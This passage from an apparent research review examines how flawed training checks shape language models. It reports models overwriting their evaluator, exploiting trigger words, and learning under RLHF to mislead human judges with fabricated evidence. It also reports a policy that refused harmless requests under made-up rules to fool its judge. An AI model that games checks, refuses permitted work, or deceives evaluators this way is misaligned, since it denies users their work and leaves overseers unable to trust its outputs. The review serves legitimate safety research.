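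In the worked example from the previous section, the model starts with 70% right answers, 20% easy errors and 10% hard errors, and the check accepts 5% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones. Suppose each round of training reweights the answers by pass rate, as one pass of the filter did. This is simpler than GRPO, whose steps also depend on how common an answer is, so the timing would differ in a real run.

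| Rounds | Right, no false alarms | Hard errors | J | Right, 15% false alarms | Hard errors | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 0.67 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 87.5% | 11.3% | 0.19 | 85.6% | 12.9% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0.11 | 86.1% | 13.8% | −0.04 |
| 20 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.10 | 69.1% | 30.9% | −0.05 |
| 35 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.10 | 48.6% | 51.4% | −0.05 |

If the check accepts every right answer, hard-to-detect errors become rarer, but slowly. Their ratio to right answers shrinks by a tenth each round, from 1:7 at the start to about 1:58 after 20 rounds. If all wrong answers passed at the average rate of one in three, the ratio of wrong to right answers would be 1:189 after four rounds.

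If the check rejects 15% of right answers at random, 85% of right answers pass, compared with 90% of hard errors, so the ratio of hard errors to right answers rises every round. Accuracy peaks at 86.1% after two rounds. By round 20 it is lower than before training, and in round 35 hard errors become more common than right answers.

Accuracy still rises for exactly as long as J is positive, as the law of motion predicts, but J changes during training. Two-thirds of the wrong answers are easy errors at first, so the initial J of about 0.52 mostly reflects errors that training is about to remove. J falls to 0.04 after one round and is negative after two. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that pass rates may drift during training, but they held them fixed in their experiments.

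The result also depends on which right answers the check rejects. Suppose it always accepts 85% of them, perhaps those in a standard format, and always rejects the other 15%. The pass rates and the initial J are the same as before, but training now favours right answers in the accepted format, because they always pass and the hard errors sometimes fail. After 20 rounds there are about 49 right answers for every hard error. Two checks with the same initial J can therefore lead to opposite results.

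A false-alarm rate of 15% is plausible. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers reject 7–14% of right answers on average, often because of formatting or notation. But these checkers accept very few wrong answers, and a takeover requires a check that makes both kinds of error.

### Errors a model can learn to produce

Some errors that a check misses share a feature that makes the check accept them. These errors are exploitable, because a model can learn to add that feature to any answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared exploitable errors with random ones on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. This task let them train with a faulty check while measuring progress with a perfect one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, then tested each on 500 new sums.

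| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, % right | OLMo3-7B, % right |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect check | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

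Random mistakes by the check did little harm to the Qwen model, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the check rejected half of the model's right answers. The systematic rules did far more damage. By about step 50, the check with the 10% tolerance was passing nearly every wrong answer. Every answer in a group then usually got the same reward and the model stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The "Certainly" rule also led to a plateau, and the "python" rule led to a collapse.

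The last three checks in the table accept every right answer, so J could never fall below zero. It came close to zero when almost everything passed, but the law of motion would then predict stagnation, not that a model will forget how to add. A likely reason for the collapse is that training strengthens ways of answering, which carry over from one sum to the next, and the model can't simply give the right answer more often. At the start, the Qwen model's ordinary working is right about one time in five, whereas an answer containing "python" always passes.

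The effect of a trigger depends on what the model writes with it. The models trained with the "Certainly" rule mostly put the word in front of correct working. Those trained with the "python" rule wrote something like a Python program and then made up its output. For the sum above, one gave −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measured this link with the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect check. It is positive when those answers are right more often than the model's other answers. They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. "Reason step by" was in 12.8% of OLMo's answers before training and was associated with wrong answers. When the check rewarded it, the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over, and its score fell to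 2%. "To the result" was about as common but was associated with right answers, and the model's score levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" was associated with wrong answers but was less common, at 5.9%. It disappeared during training, and the model's score reached 89%.

A rare trigger that occurs with bad answers tends to vanish, while a common one can ruin the model. A rare trigger that occurs with good answers can spread along with them. "Add the first" started at 5.1% and led to a plateau at 72%.

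How often the check accepts wrong answers at the start is a poor guide to the outcome. When the researchers made the check accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. Models could also still improve when the check initially rejected nearly every right answer. One check rejected all right answers written in English, so its J was close to zero at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at the sums.

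A trigger also has to be reliable. With a "python" rule that worked 80% of the time, the models learned slowly but no longer collapsed completely, and with one that worked half the time they hardly used it. Initial pass rates alone can't explain why, because a trigger that works half the time still passes more often than a model that is right one time in five. Answers worked out without the trigger may have become right more than half the time before use of the trigger could spread.

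Some systematic errors are hard for a model to exploit. When the check accepted wrong answers only if their length fell within a certain range, the models rarely learned to write answers of that length, and the errors only slowed training. Ranges around 300 tokens were an exception, probably because trained models write answers of about that length anyway.

These experiments used one type of arithmetic problem and rules the researchers invented, which makes the mechanism easy to see but gives little evidence of how often real checks have such holes. The pattern was the same with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

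### A leaky test suite

Zhang studied the holes in tests that developers actually use, the original MBPP tests discussed in the previous section. The preregistered experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks in two sets of runs. One set used the original tests, about three per task, as the check. The other used about a hundred extra tests per task instead. Every run lasted 400 steps, and each set used five random seeds. Zhang then scored the models with the extra tests on 292 tasks not used in training.

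The leaky tests inflated the model's reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. On the new tasks, the model trained with them did only 0.20 points worse than the other model. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

Missed errors did not spread during training. Of the programs that passed the leaky tests, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Simple selection would produce much the same result, because a wrong program that the tests miss passes every time, as does a right one if the tests have no false alarms. If the hard errors in the worked example passed 100% of the time, their ratio to right answers would stay at 1:7 throughout training. Rad and colleagues' law, by contrast, implies that wrong answers die out whenever J is positive.

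The models also made these errors before training. To check the recurring mistakes that earned the most reward, Zhang had untrained models attempt the same tasks. In 9 of 11 cases (7 of 11 by another way of averaging), the mistake was at least as common among the untrained models' wrong programs that passed the leaky tests as it was after training. Sixteen sample programs per task, written before training, predicted on which tasks wrong programs would earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

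In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so the update favoured only wrong programs. Yet Zhang found no sign that the model learned to exploit the tests. The most common mistake appeared in 55 confirmed wrong programs, no two of them identical.

In 800-step runs with two other small models, the share of groups that rewarded only missed errors did not grow either. The evidence is weaker for the Llama model, where an increase of about four percentage points would have had roughly a 63% chance of going unnoticed.

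The main difference from the arithmetic experiments is probably how widely a gap in the check can be exploited. Adding "Certainly" works on every sum, but a gap in one task's tests, such as a lack of decimals in the input, helps only programs that mishandle decimals in that task. Training therefore has no general habit to strengthen. Longer tasks and larger models may offer more habits that work across tasks. Zhang limits the claims to models of 1–1.5 billion parameters and short programs.

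### Existing errors and new ones

Training can amplify an error the model already makes or lead it to make errors it hardly ever made before. The difference is one of degree, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. But training cannot reward an answer that never appears, and a very unlikely answer will probably not appear in a run of limited length. Each arithmetic run drew 128,000 answers, so a kind of answer the model gives once in ten million attempts had only about a 1.3% chance of appearing even once.

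When Egashira and colleagues started from a version of Qwen that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, the "python" rule did no harm, because the model never wrote the word during training. With most of the tolerance rules, though, this version did worse than the untuned models. It could already get close to the right answer, and its accuracy eventually collapsed with all but the tightest tolerance.

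Training amplifies an error that already appears in the samples and passes the check more often than the model's alternatives. A developer can look for such errors before training, as Zhang did. But an error that passes just as often as right answers do keeps the same ratio to them, and its share of all answers grows only as caught errors disappear.

New errors occur when rewards move the model towards answers it rarely gave at first. The check that rejected English is an example involving false alarms. Almost all answers were in English at the start, so the few that passed were strongly reinforced, and the models soon switched to another language or to text that the detector misclassified.

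Gupta and Joshi describe several models that learned to exploit weaknesses in a check during training. One language-model judge tended to accept phrases that typically open a reasoned answer, and 94% of the outputs of a model trained with it became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers. The models may have occasionally produced such outputs before training, so training could have made a rare output far more common.

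A model that can alter the check can also learn to pass it that way. In experiments by Wu and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, models could overwrite the program that evaluated their code. Early attempts to do this failed and the models went back to writing ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its answers and solving 1.2% of the problems. Tampering emerged most readily when models could earn little reward by solving the problems properly.

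Earlier training can also introduce the error. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on worked solutions from another model, 1.2% of which contained tampering. During reinforcement learning, two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to tamper within 100 steps. Without the worked solutions, two of eight models learned to tamper.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the type of mistake a check makes affects training more than how often it makes mistakes. In their account, random mistakes mostly slow learning down. Mistakes the model can exploit cause plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when the check initially accepts few wrong answers. Systematic mistakes that the model cannot trigger tend to reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm, as in Zhang's experiment. Zhu and Kang found a gradual loss when they replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers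 the model had given. Accuracy fell further as they replaced more answers, by up to 9.8 points on average across five mathematics benchmarks.

The evidence for this is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematical tasks. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of checks on long tasks where a model takes several actions, although audits have found flaws in such checks. Nobody has extended Rad and colleagues' theory from random mistakes to exploitable ones.

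Researchers also don't usually measure how a check's pass rates change as the model improves, which the worked example suggests matters most. Almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a check that worked without a reference answer accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one. If something similar happens as a single model improves during training, a J measured at the start will be too high even if the model hasn't learned to trick the check.

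## Whether human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing

When people judge the answers, training on their verdicts should in principle favour wrong answers that people tend to accept. RLHF can have this effect only if the reward model shares some of people's weaknesses and the model being trained learns to exploit those shared weaknesses.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people accepted far more of the models' wrong answers after RLHF, although the models had hardly improved. A later re-examination of the code found faults that probably explain much of the effect on one of the study's two tasks.

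### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward measures what developers really want, such as a correct answer, and usually comes from experts who work without a time limit. The human reward is one person's judgement, made in limited time. The training reward is a cheaper, automatic substitute for the human reward.

A model that exploits only the training reward is fairly easy to catch. In one earlier experiment, a model trained to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality, wrote summaries that people could barely read. Wen and colleagues looked for a rise in both the training reward and the human reward without a matching rise in the oracle reward. They called this U-Sophistry, short for "unintended sophistry".

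The name distinguishes their study from earlier ones, in which researchers deliberately induced misleading behaviour through the prompt, the training data or a reward designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues call that I-Sophistry and describe their own set-up as standard. The later dispute is largely about whether that description is accurate.

### The experiment

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the four answers to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

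Wen and colleagues started from two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They first trained each on examples of good answers and then applied reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models for the questions. They trained the task-specific one on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

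Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, they saw that people often judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. They therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, those that most of the starting model's programs passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The full set of tests had a lower correlation with the verdicts, at 0.49.

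In the evaluation, 35 native English speakers judged the answers to the questions and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice. Evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Three minutes is not enough to read 5,000 tokens, so people had to search the passage for the relevant part.

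Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted only ratings above 50% as acceptance, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection. They paid evaluators more for correct verdicts to encourage care.

### What people accepted

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them, and so did the evaluators' mistakes.

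| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

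If accuracy stays the same, approval and people's mistakes in judging answers can rise by equal amounts only if people accept right answers as often as before. In programming the two rises were 14.3 and 14.4 points, so essentially all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, mistakes rose by nearly ten points more than approval, so people also rejected more right answers than before.

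With two options and about half the answers right, the share of wrong verdicts equals (1 − J)/2, where J is Youden's index. By this calculation, the evaluators' J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward model, and from about 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one. In the second case, evaluators did worse than chance, so further training on their verdicts would have rewarded wrong answers more often than right ones.

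### Why the comparison covers only questions that both models got wrong

The table's figures for the share of wrong outputs accepted cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Training may change which questions a model gets wrong. If it had corrected the errors on easy questions, the remaining errors would have been on hard questions, where people are easier to fool. Evaluators would then have accepted a larger share of wrong outputs even if no individual answer had become more convincing. Comparing the same questions removes this filtering effect.

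Each QuALITY question had only one wrong option, so the two models' wrong answers to a question could differ only in their arguments. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore measures how much more persuasive the arguments had become.

This method leaves a smaller sample. In each setting, Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions from those that the two models both got right or both got wrong, in balanced numbers, so each missed-error rate is based on roughly 100 questions. The starting model was the same in both question-answering settings, but its missed-error rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other because the questions differed. The reported rises of 18 to 24 points are much larger than that difference, which gives some idea of the noise.

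Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few easily misled evaluators had produced the result. A paired test of each evaluator's error rate before and after RLHF gave p-values of 0.003 for both question settings and 0.049 for programming, which had only ten evaluators. The evaluators had not made less effort after RLHF either. They used their full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds, against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

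### How the wrong outputs changed

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. The invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer before RLHF, and became more convincing afterwards. In one example, the RLHF-trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also selected real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even people who checked the quotation.

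The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed at once. The trained model kept to one answer, and its reasoning errors were subtler, such as a doubtful causal claim.

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case the evaluator accepted the trained model's program even though it passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The trained model had never seen the evaluators' tests, but training had rewarded it for passing simple tests, which are the kind people write under time pressure.

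The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that pass a weak set of tests tend to be less readable, even when the model has not been trained on verdicts. Training seems to have made such programs more common in Wen and colleagues' experiment, although the length limits discussed below may also have encouraged dense code.

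People's confidence in wrong answers rose as well. On the questions, more evaluators accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence after RLHF. On the programs, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because people knew the problems were difficult and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### Training on the oracle reward

Reinforcement learning might make outputs more convincing whatever the reward, in which case the weaknesses of the training reward would not be the cause. To test this, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the oracle reward, which was given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. People then judged the outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions.

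With the oracle reward, correctness did rise, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The missed-error rate increased much less than it had with the ordinary training rewards. On the questions, evaluators often chose "unsure", since the oracle reward depended only on the chosen answer and did not reward better arguments. On the programs, people's confidence matched the truth better than before.

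The comparison supports the view that a flawed reward produced the persuasive errors, but it does not show which flaw was responsible. The oracle reward was accurate, unlike the training rewards, and on the questions it also did not depend on the arguments. Wen and colleagues did not test a reward based on accurate judgments of the arguments.

### A probe that missed the errors

Developers might hope to spot a misleading model from its internal workings instead of its outputs. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that this could work for a "sleeper agent", a model that a team including several of them had deliberately trained to write vulnerable code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They used two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is helpful, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the model's activations (the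 numbers it computes while processing text) for one answer from those for the other to get a direction, then scored each new output by how far its activations lay along that direction.

That probe separated the sleeper agent's bad outputs from its good ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues trained a stronger probe, a small neural network, on the same kind of activations and tried many settings, but even the best was not much better than guessing on their own RLHF model.

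Wen and colleagues reasonably conclude that a method tested only on deliberately induced misbehaviour may not work on the unintended kind, but the model may still have had some internal sign of its errors. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats the result as a failure of the probe to transfer from one task to another. A sleeper agent also switches between two ways of behaving, which probably leaves a clear internal trace, whereas a model that simply gets a problem wrong does not switch. If nothing inside that model marks its answer as wrong, a probe of this kind cannot detect the error.

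### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the question-answering part of the experiment with the general reward model. At first they got the same pattern, with the training reward rising while accuracy fell a little.

They also found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model, published by Wen and colleagues, already answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that nearly always picks the same letter is right about half the time on two-option questions, so training could change only the argument.

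The cause seemed to be in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was necessary, but this limit was less than an eighth of that. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, and it judged that the shortened one was not enough to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. A model that was always right on the remaining 12–14% and guessed on the rest would have reached an accuracy of only about 56–57%. The actual model started at about 52%, so it could gain very little by getting more answers right.

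The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible, but could not tell whether it was true or whether a quotation was real, so the model faced no penalty for inventing one. The published paper does not mention the shortened or missing stories.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because it could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time accuracy rose during training, from 49% to 72%, along with the training reward. In the original set-up, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

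To test how much the missing text mattered, they cut the stories again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from using the full stories. But the training reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Although they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text in their summary, the newer model or the revised instructions must have removed part of the problem, since that pattern disappeared even with the stories cut short.

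In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the training reward went up and accuracy went down. Wen and colleagues' main claim requires only that approval rises while accuracy stays flat. A model whose accuracy stays near chance while its arguments improve would not meet Chandna and colleagues' definition, but it could still be more convincing when wrong.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the rerun. It covers one of the three settings, and each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, a lot for an academic budget. They did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model, though they see no reason why it would have avoided the same faults. They also ran no human study, so they measured accuracy and the training reward but not what people believed.

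On the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found milder faults and did not test their effect. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model with little room for a solution may write dense code, which people find harder to check. That might explain some of the loss of readability, but the researchers do not expect it to explain most of the effect on this task.

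### The reply

Wen and colleagues accept that the reward models were flawed and say that this was deliberate, to simulate flawed supervision. They argue that people with little time cannot check every answer against a long text, that earlier studies had also used judges who lacked the full passage, that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They see intention as a matter of degree and still count misleading people as unintended. They did not prompt the model to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or reward deception explicitly, and they consider the reward models' flaws different enough from people's own weaknesses.

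The argument about supervision has some force, since the study was designed to examine weak judges. But a judge without the passage cannot look up a quotation, which a person with the passage can do even in three minutes. In the earlier studies, judges could make up for the missing text by, for example, following a debate or using a tool that verified quotations. The argument also does not justify cutting the story for the model that answers the question, since this does not simulate a limited judge. It makes the task nearly impossible, so the model can raise its reward only by sounding better.

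### Which claims survive

Evaluators accepted far more wrong answers from these models after RLHF, on the same questions and with the same effort, and the re-examination provides no evidence against that. The finding shows that training can make arguments for a fixed wrong answer much more persuasive when the reward depends on plausibility and the model is unlikely to be right.

The claim that a standard RLHF pipeline has this effect does not hold for the question-answering task. A developer who noticed that a model's input was missing most of the text it was answering questions about would normally fix that before training. In the one setting that Chandna and colleagues fixed, the model learned to answer correctly more often.

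The programming result is better supported, but it does not really test RLHF as developers usually practise it, because the reward was a pair of easy tests chosen to imitate what people do. The setup is closer to Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, in which missed errors did not spread. Wen and colleagues, however, used harder problems and much weaker tests, the two easiest out of an average of 34, which left much more room for wrong programs to pass. People's acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points.

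It is still unknown whether RLHF without these faults makes the remaining wrong answers more convincing. The repaired model is right 72% of the time, but nobody in the re-examination showed people the 28% of answers that were wrong. Those answers could have become more convincing even as the model became more accurate. Suppose they were as convincing as the wrong answers in the original study with the general reward model, where people accepted 70.2% of them. People would then accept wrong answers to about 20% of all questions, compared with about 23% before training and about 35% after the original training. They would accept fewer wrong answers overall than before training, but each wrong answer would be harder to catch.

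Despite their criticism of Wen and colleagues' experiment, Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in deployed products. Those cases involved feedback from users, which they regard as importantly different from the annotator judgements used in standard RLHF. They object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

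### Evidence from fabricated citations

Invented evidence was one of the main features of the persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study. Naboulsi looked for it in models that developers had already released, using 900 questions on American case law, computational science and medicine. The study first tested 12 versions of openly available models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to versions that had gone through several stages of further training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% after further training.

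When the prompt asked for citations, fabrication rose sharply in models that had received further training but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. After Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was 41.5 points. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect.

To test whether a careless judge would reward this, Naboulsi trained a small preference model only on surface features of citations. Like a reader who doesn't look up references, the model had no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

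This is consistent with training that rewards the appearance of support, but Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi expected reward-driven fabrication to rise most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. Models that have learned to follow instructions may produce citations simply because someone asked for them. The study also had no human evaluators and did not alter the reward during training, which would test the explanation directly. The model that checked whether citations existed sometimes failed to find real ones, so some of the reported fabrication rates are probably too high.

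*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared publicly available models before and after preference training and found no significant difference in how often they faked answers to harmful requests.

### Whether a stronger judge catches what the training judge missed

Wen and colleagues claim, in part, that human evaluators also miss errors shaped by the reward model. Studies that use language models as both the reward model and the evaluator can test this transfer at a much larger scale. If a stronger judge detects the errors, a developer can find them by using it to check a sample. If the stronger judge misses them too, the developer will see an improvement that isn't real.

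In some experiments, a stronger judge does catch these errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models answered medical questions and a judge scored the answers against a list of criteria. The researchers checked the judge's verdicts with a panel of leading models. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it showed no such trend. This is one of the few measurements of how many errors a check misses as training proceeds, and the weak judge got worse while its scores suggested that the model was improving. Even with the strong judge, though, judges who compared the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% of the prompts, so the criteria must have left out things that mattered.

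Errors that a judge misses can still be visible to anyone who knows the right answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes training small models with other language models' verdicts as the reward. Individual judges accepted between 47% and 99% of wrong answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did not become measurably more accurate, but its accuracy rose by about five points when the same training used the correct answers as the reward instead. An even smaller model showed no detectable gain with either reward, so the judge may not have been the obstacle there.

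Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the stronger judge also failed. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the trusted judge and had it score about 160,000 outputs from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Finally, they trained policies on the smaller judges' verdicts and had the trusted judge score the results.

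The policies learned to earn nearly the highest possible score from almost every judge they trained on. The trusted judge's assessment of them depended on how the training judge had learned to judge.

| Training judge | Agreement with the trusted judge | Trusted judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| The same, with a list of criteria for each request | 89.7 | Fell |
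| 4 billion parameters, reasoning, not copied from the trusted judge | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the trusted judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the trusted judge | 89.3 | Rose |

In the agreement column, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Agreement was measured on a fixed set of outputs before the policies were trained, and it did not predict how well they later scored with the trusted judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the trusted judge more closely than the smallest reasoning judge did, but only policies trained on the smallest reasoning judge later scored well with the trusted judge. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline in the trusted judge's scores but did not prevent it.

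Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the seemingly successful policies in the bottom two rows and found the same trick in all of them. The policy refused the user's harmless request, made up a rule that forbade it, and added text intended to persuade the judge that the refusal was a good answer. The trusted judge gave these outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this trick.

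The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 compared this policy's outputs with those of a Google model on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The policy won 89.6% of the comparisons on creative-writing prompts, which put a model with 8 billion parameters ahead of several much larger ones. It won 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of outputs used similar means to win 86.2% on those prompts, close to the score of OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models. Policies that started from two Qwen models did less well.

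Scores from the trusted judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies took some time to find the trick. A likely explanation for the difference between judges is that the policy stops exploring once it earns the maximum reward. Judges without reasoning may give that reward to cruder outputs that don't fool the trusted judge. A judge that reasons in the same way as the trusted judge isn't fooled by those outputs either, so the policy keeps exploring until it finds something that fools both. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

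Similarity between two judges therefore seems to matter more for transfer than the strength of the second one. Other results that Gupta and Joshi collected fit this. Nine leading models judging the same outputs made such similar mistakes that together they counted as only about two independent votes. Generic phrases that often open a piece of reasoning, or even single symbols, raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 80.6% for one Llama judge and 66.8% for one Qwen judge, but only to 14.6% for GPT-4o, though larger judges were not reliably harder to fool.

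A check that differs more from the training judge can still find the problem. In one study, researchers trained a policy using rewards from a model that scored each step of its reasoning. When they had the responses rephrased, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared, because it had depended on the wording rather than the reasoning. In another study, an auditing agent without access to the judge identified all six training runs in which a policy had learned to exploit the judge.

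People also differ from language-model judges in what convinces them, which limits how far these experiments apply to human evaluators. The refusals that won Liu and colleagues' comparisons would hardly convince a person who had asked for an essay, and the researchers found the pattern by reading the outputs. By contrast, people read Wen and colleagues' wrong answers closely, for as long as they were allowed, and still accepted them.

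## Discarding, penalising or withholding detected mistakes

A developer with a check that catches some of a model's mistakes can discard the flagged outputs during training, so that the model learns nothing from them, or penalise them, so that similar outputs become less likely. The developer can also keep the check out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the finished model. These three options differ in how strongly they reward the model for getting past the check.

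### Saving the check for the end

Some AI safety researchers use a hypothetical example to argue for keeping the check out of training. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that pursues the aims its developers intended, but nine in ten of the ideas produce a misaligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to its parameters to pass while staying misaligned.

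If the developer tests each finished model, discards those that fail and moves on to another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models, of which 9 pass, and 90 produce misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. The rule is the same as for resampling answers, but applied to whole models. Since 18% of models pass, the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

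If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, the chance of an aligned model may stay at 10%. Training changes the parameters until the model passes, and the easiest change is to make a misaligned model pass without aligning it. Almost every model then passes, so a pass is no longer evidence of alignment. Similarly, testing a pupil on twenty words drawn from a list of a thousand gives a good idea of how many of the thousand the pupil knows, unless the pupil sees the twenty words in advance.

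The 50% follows arithmetically from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about which change training would produce first. If becoming aligned took a smaller change than evading the test, penalties could do better than 50%.

The 50% also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. They probably don't, because alignment may turn out to be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that the whole list is bad, just as a rejected program is evidence that the task is hard. The chance is therefore 10% if the first model fails and the second passes, and just over 1% if two fail before a third passes. A developer who carries on until some model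 passes ends up with an aligned one 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

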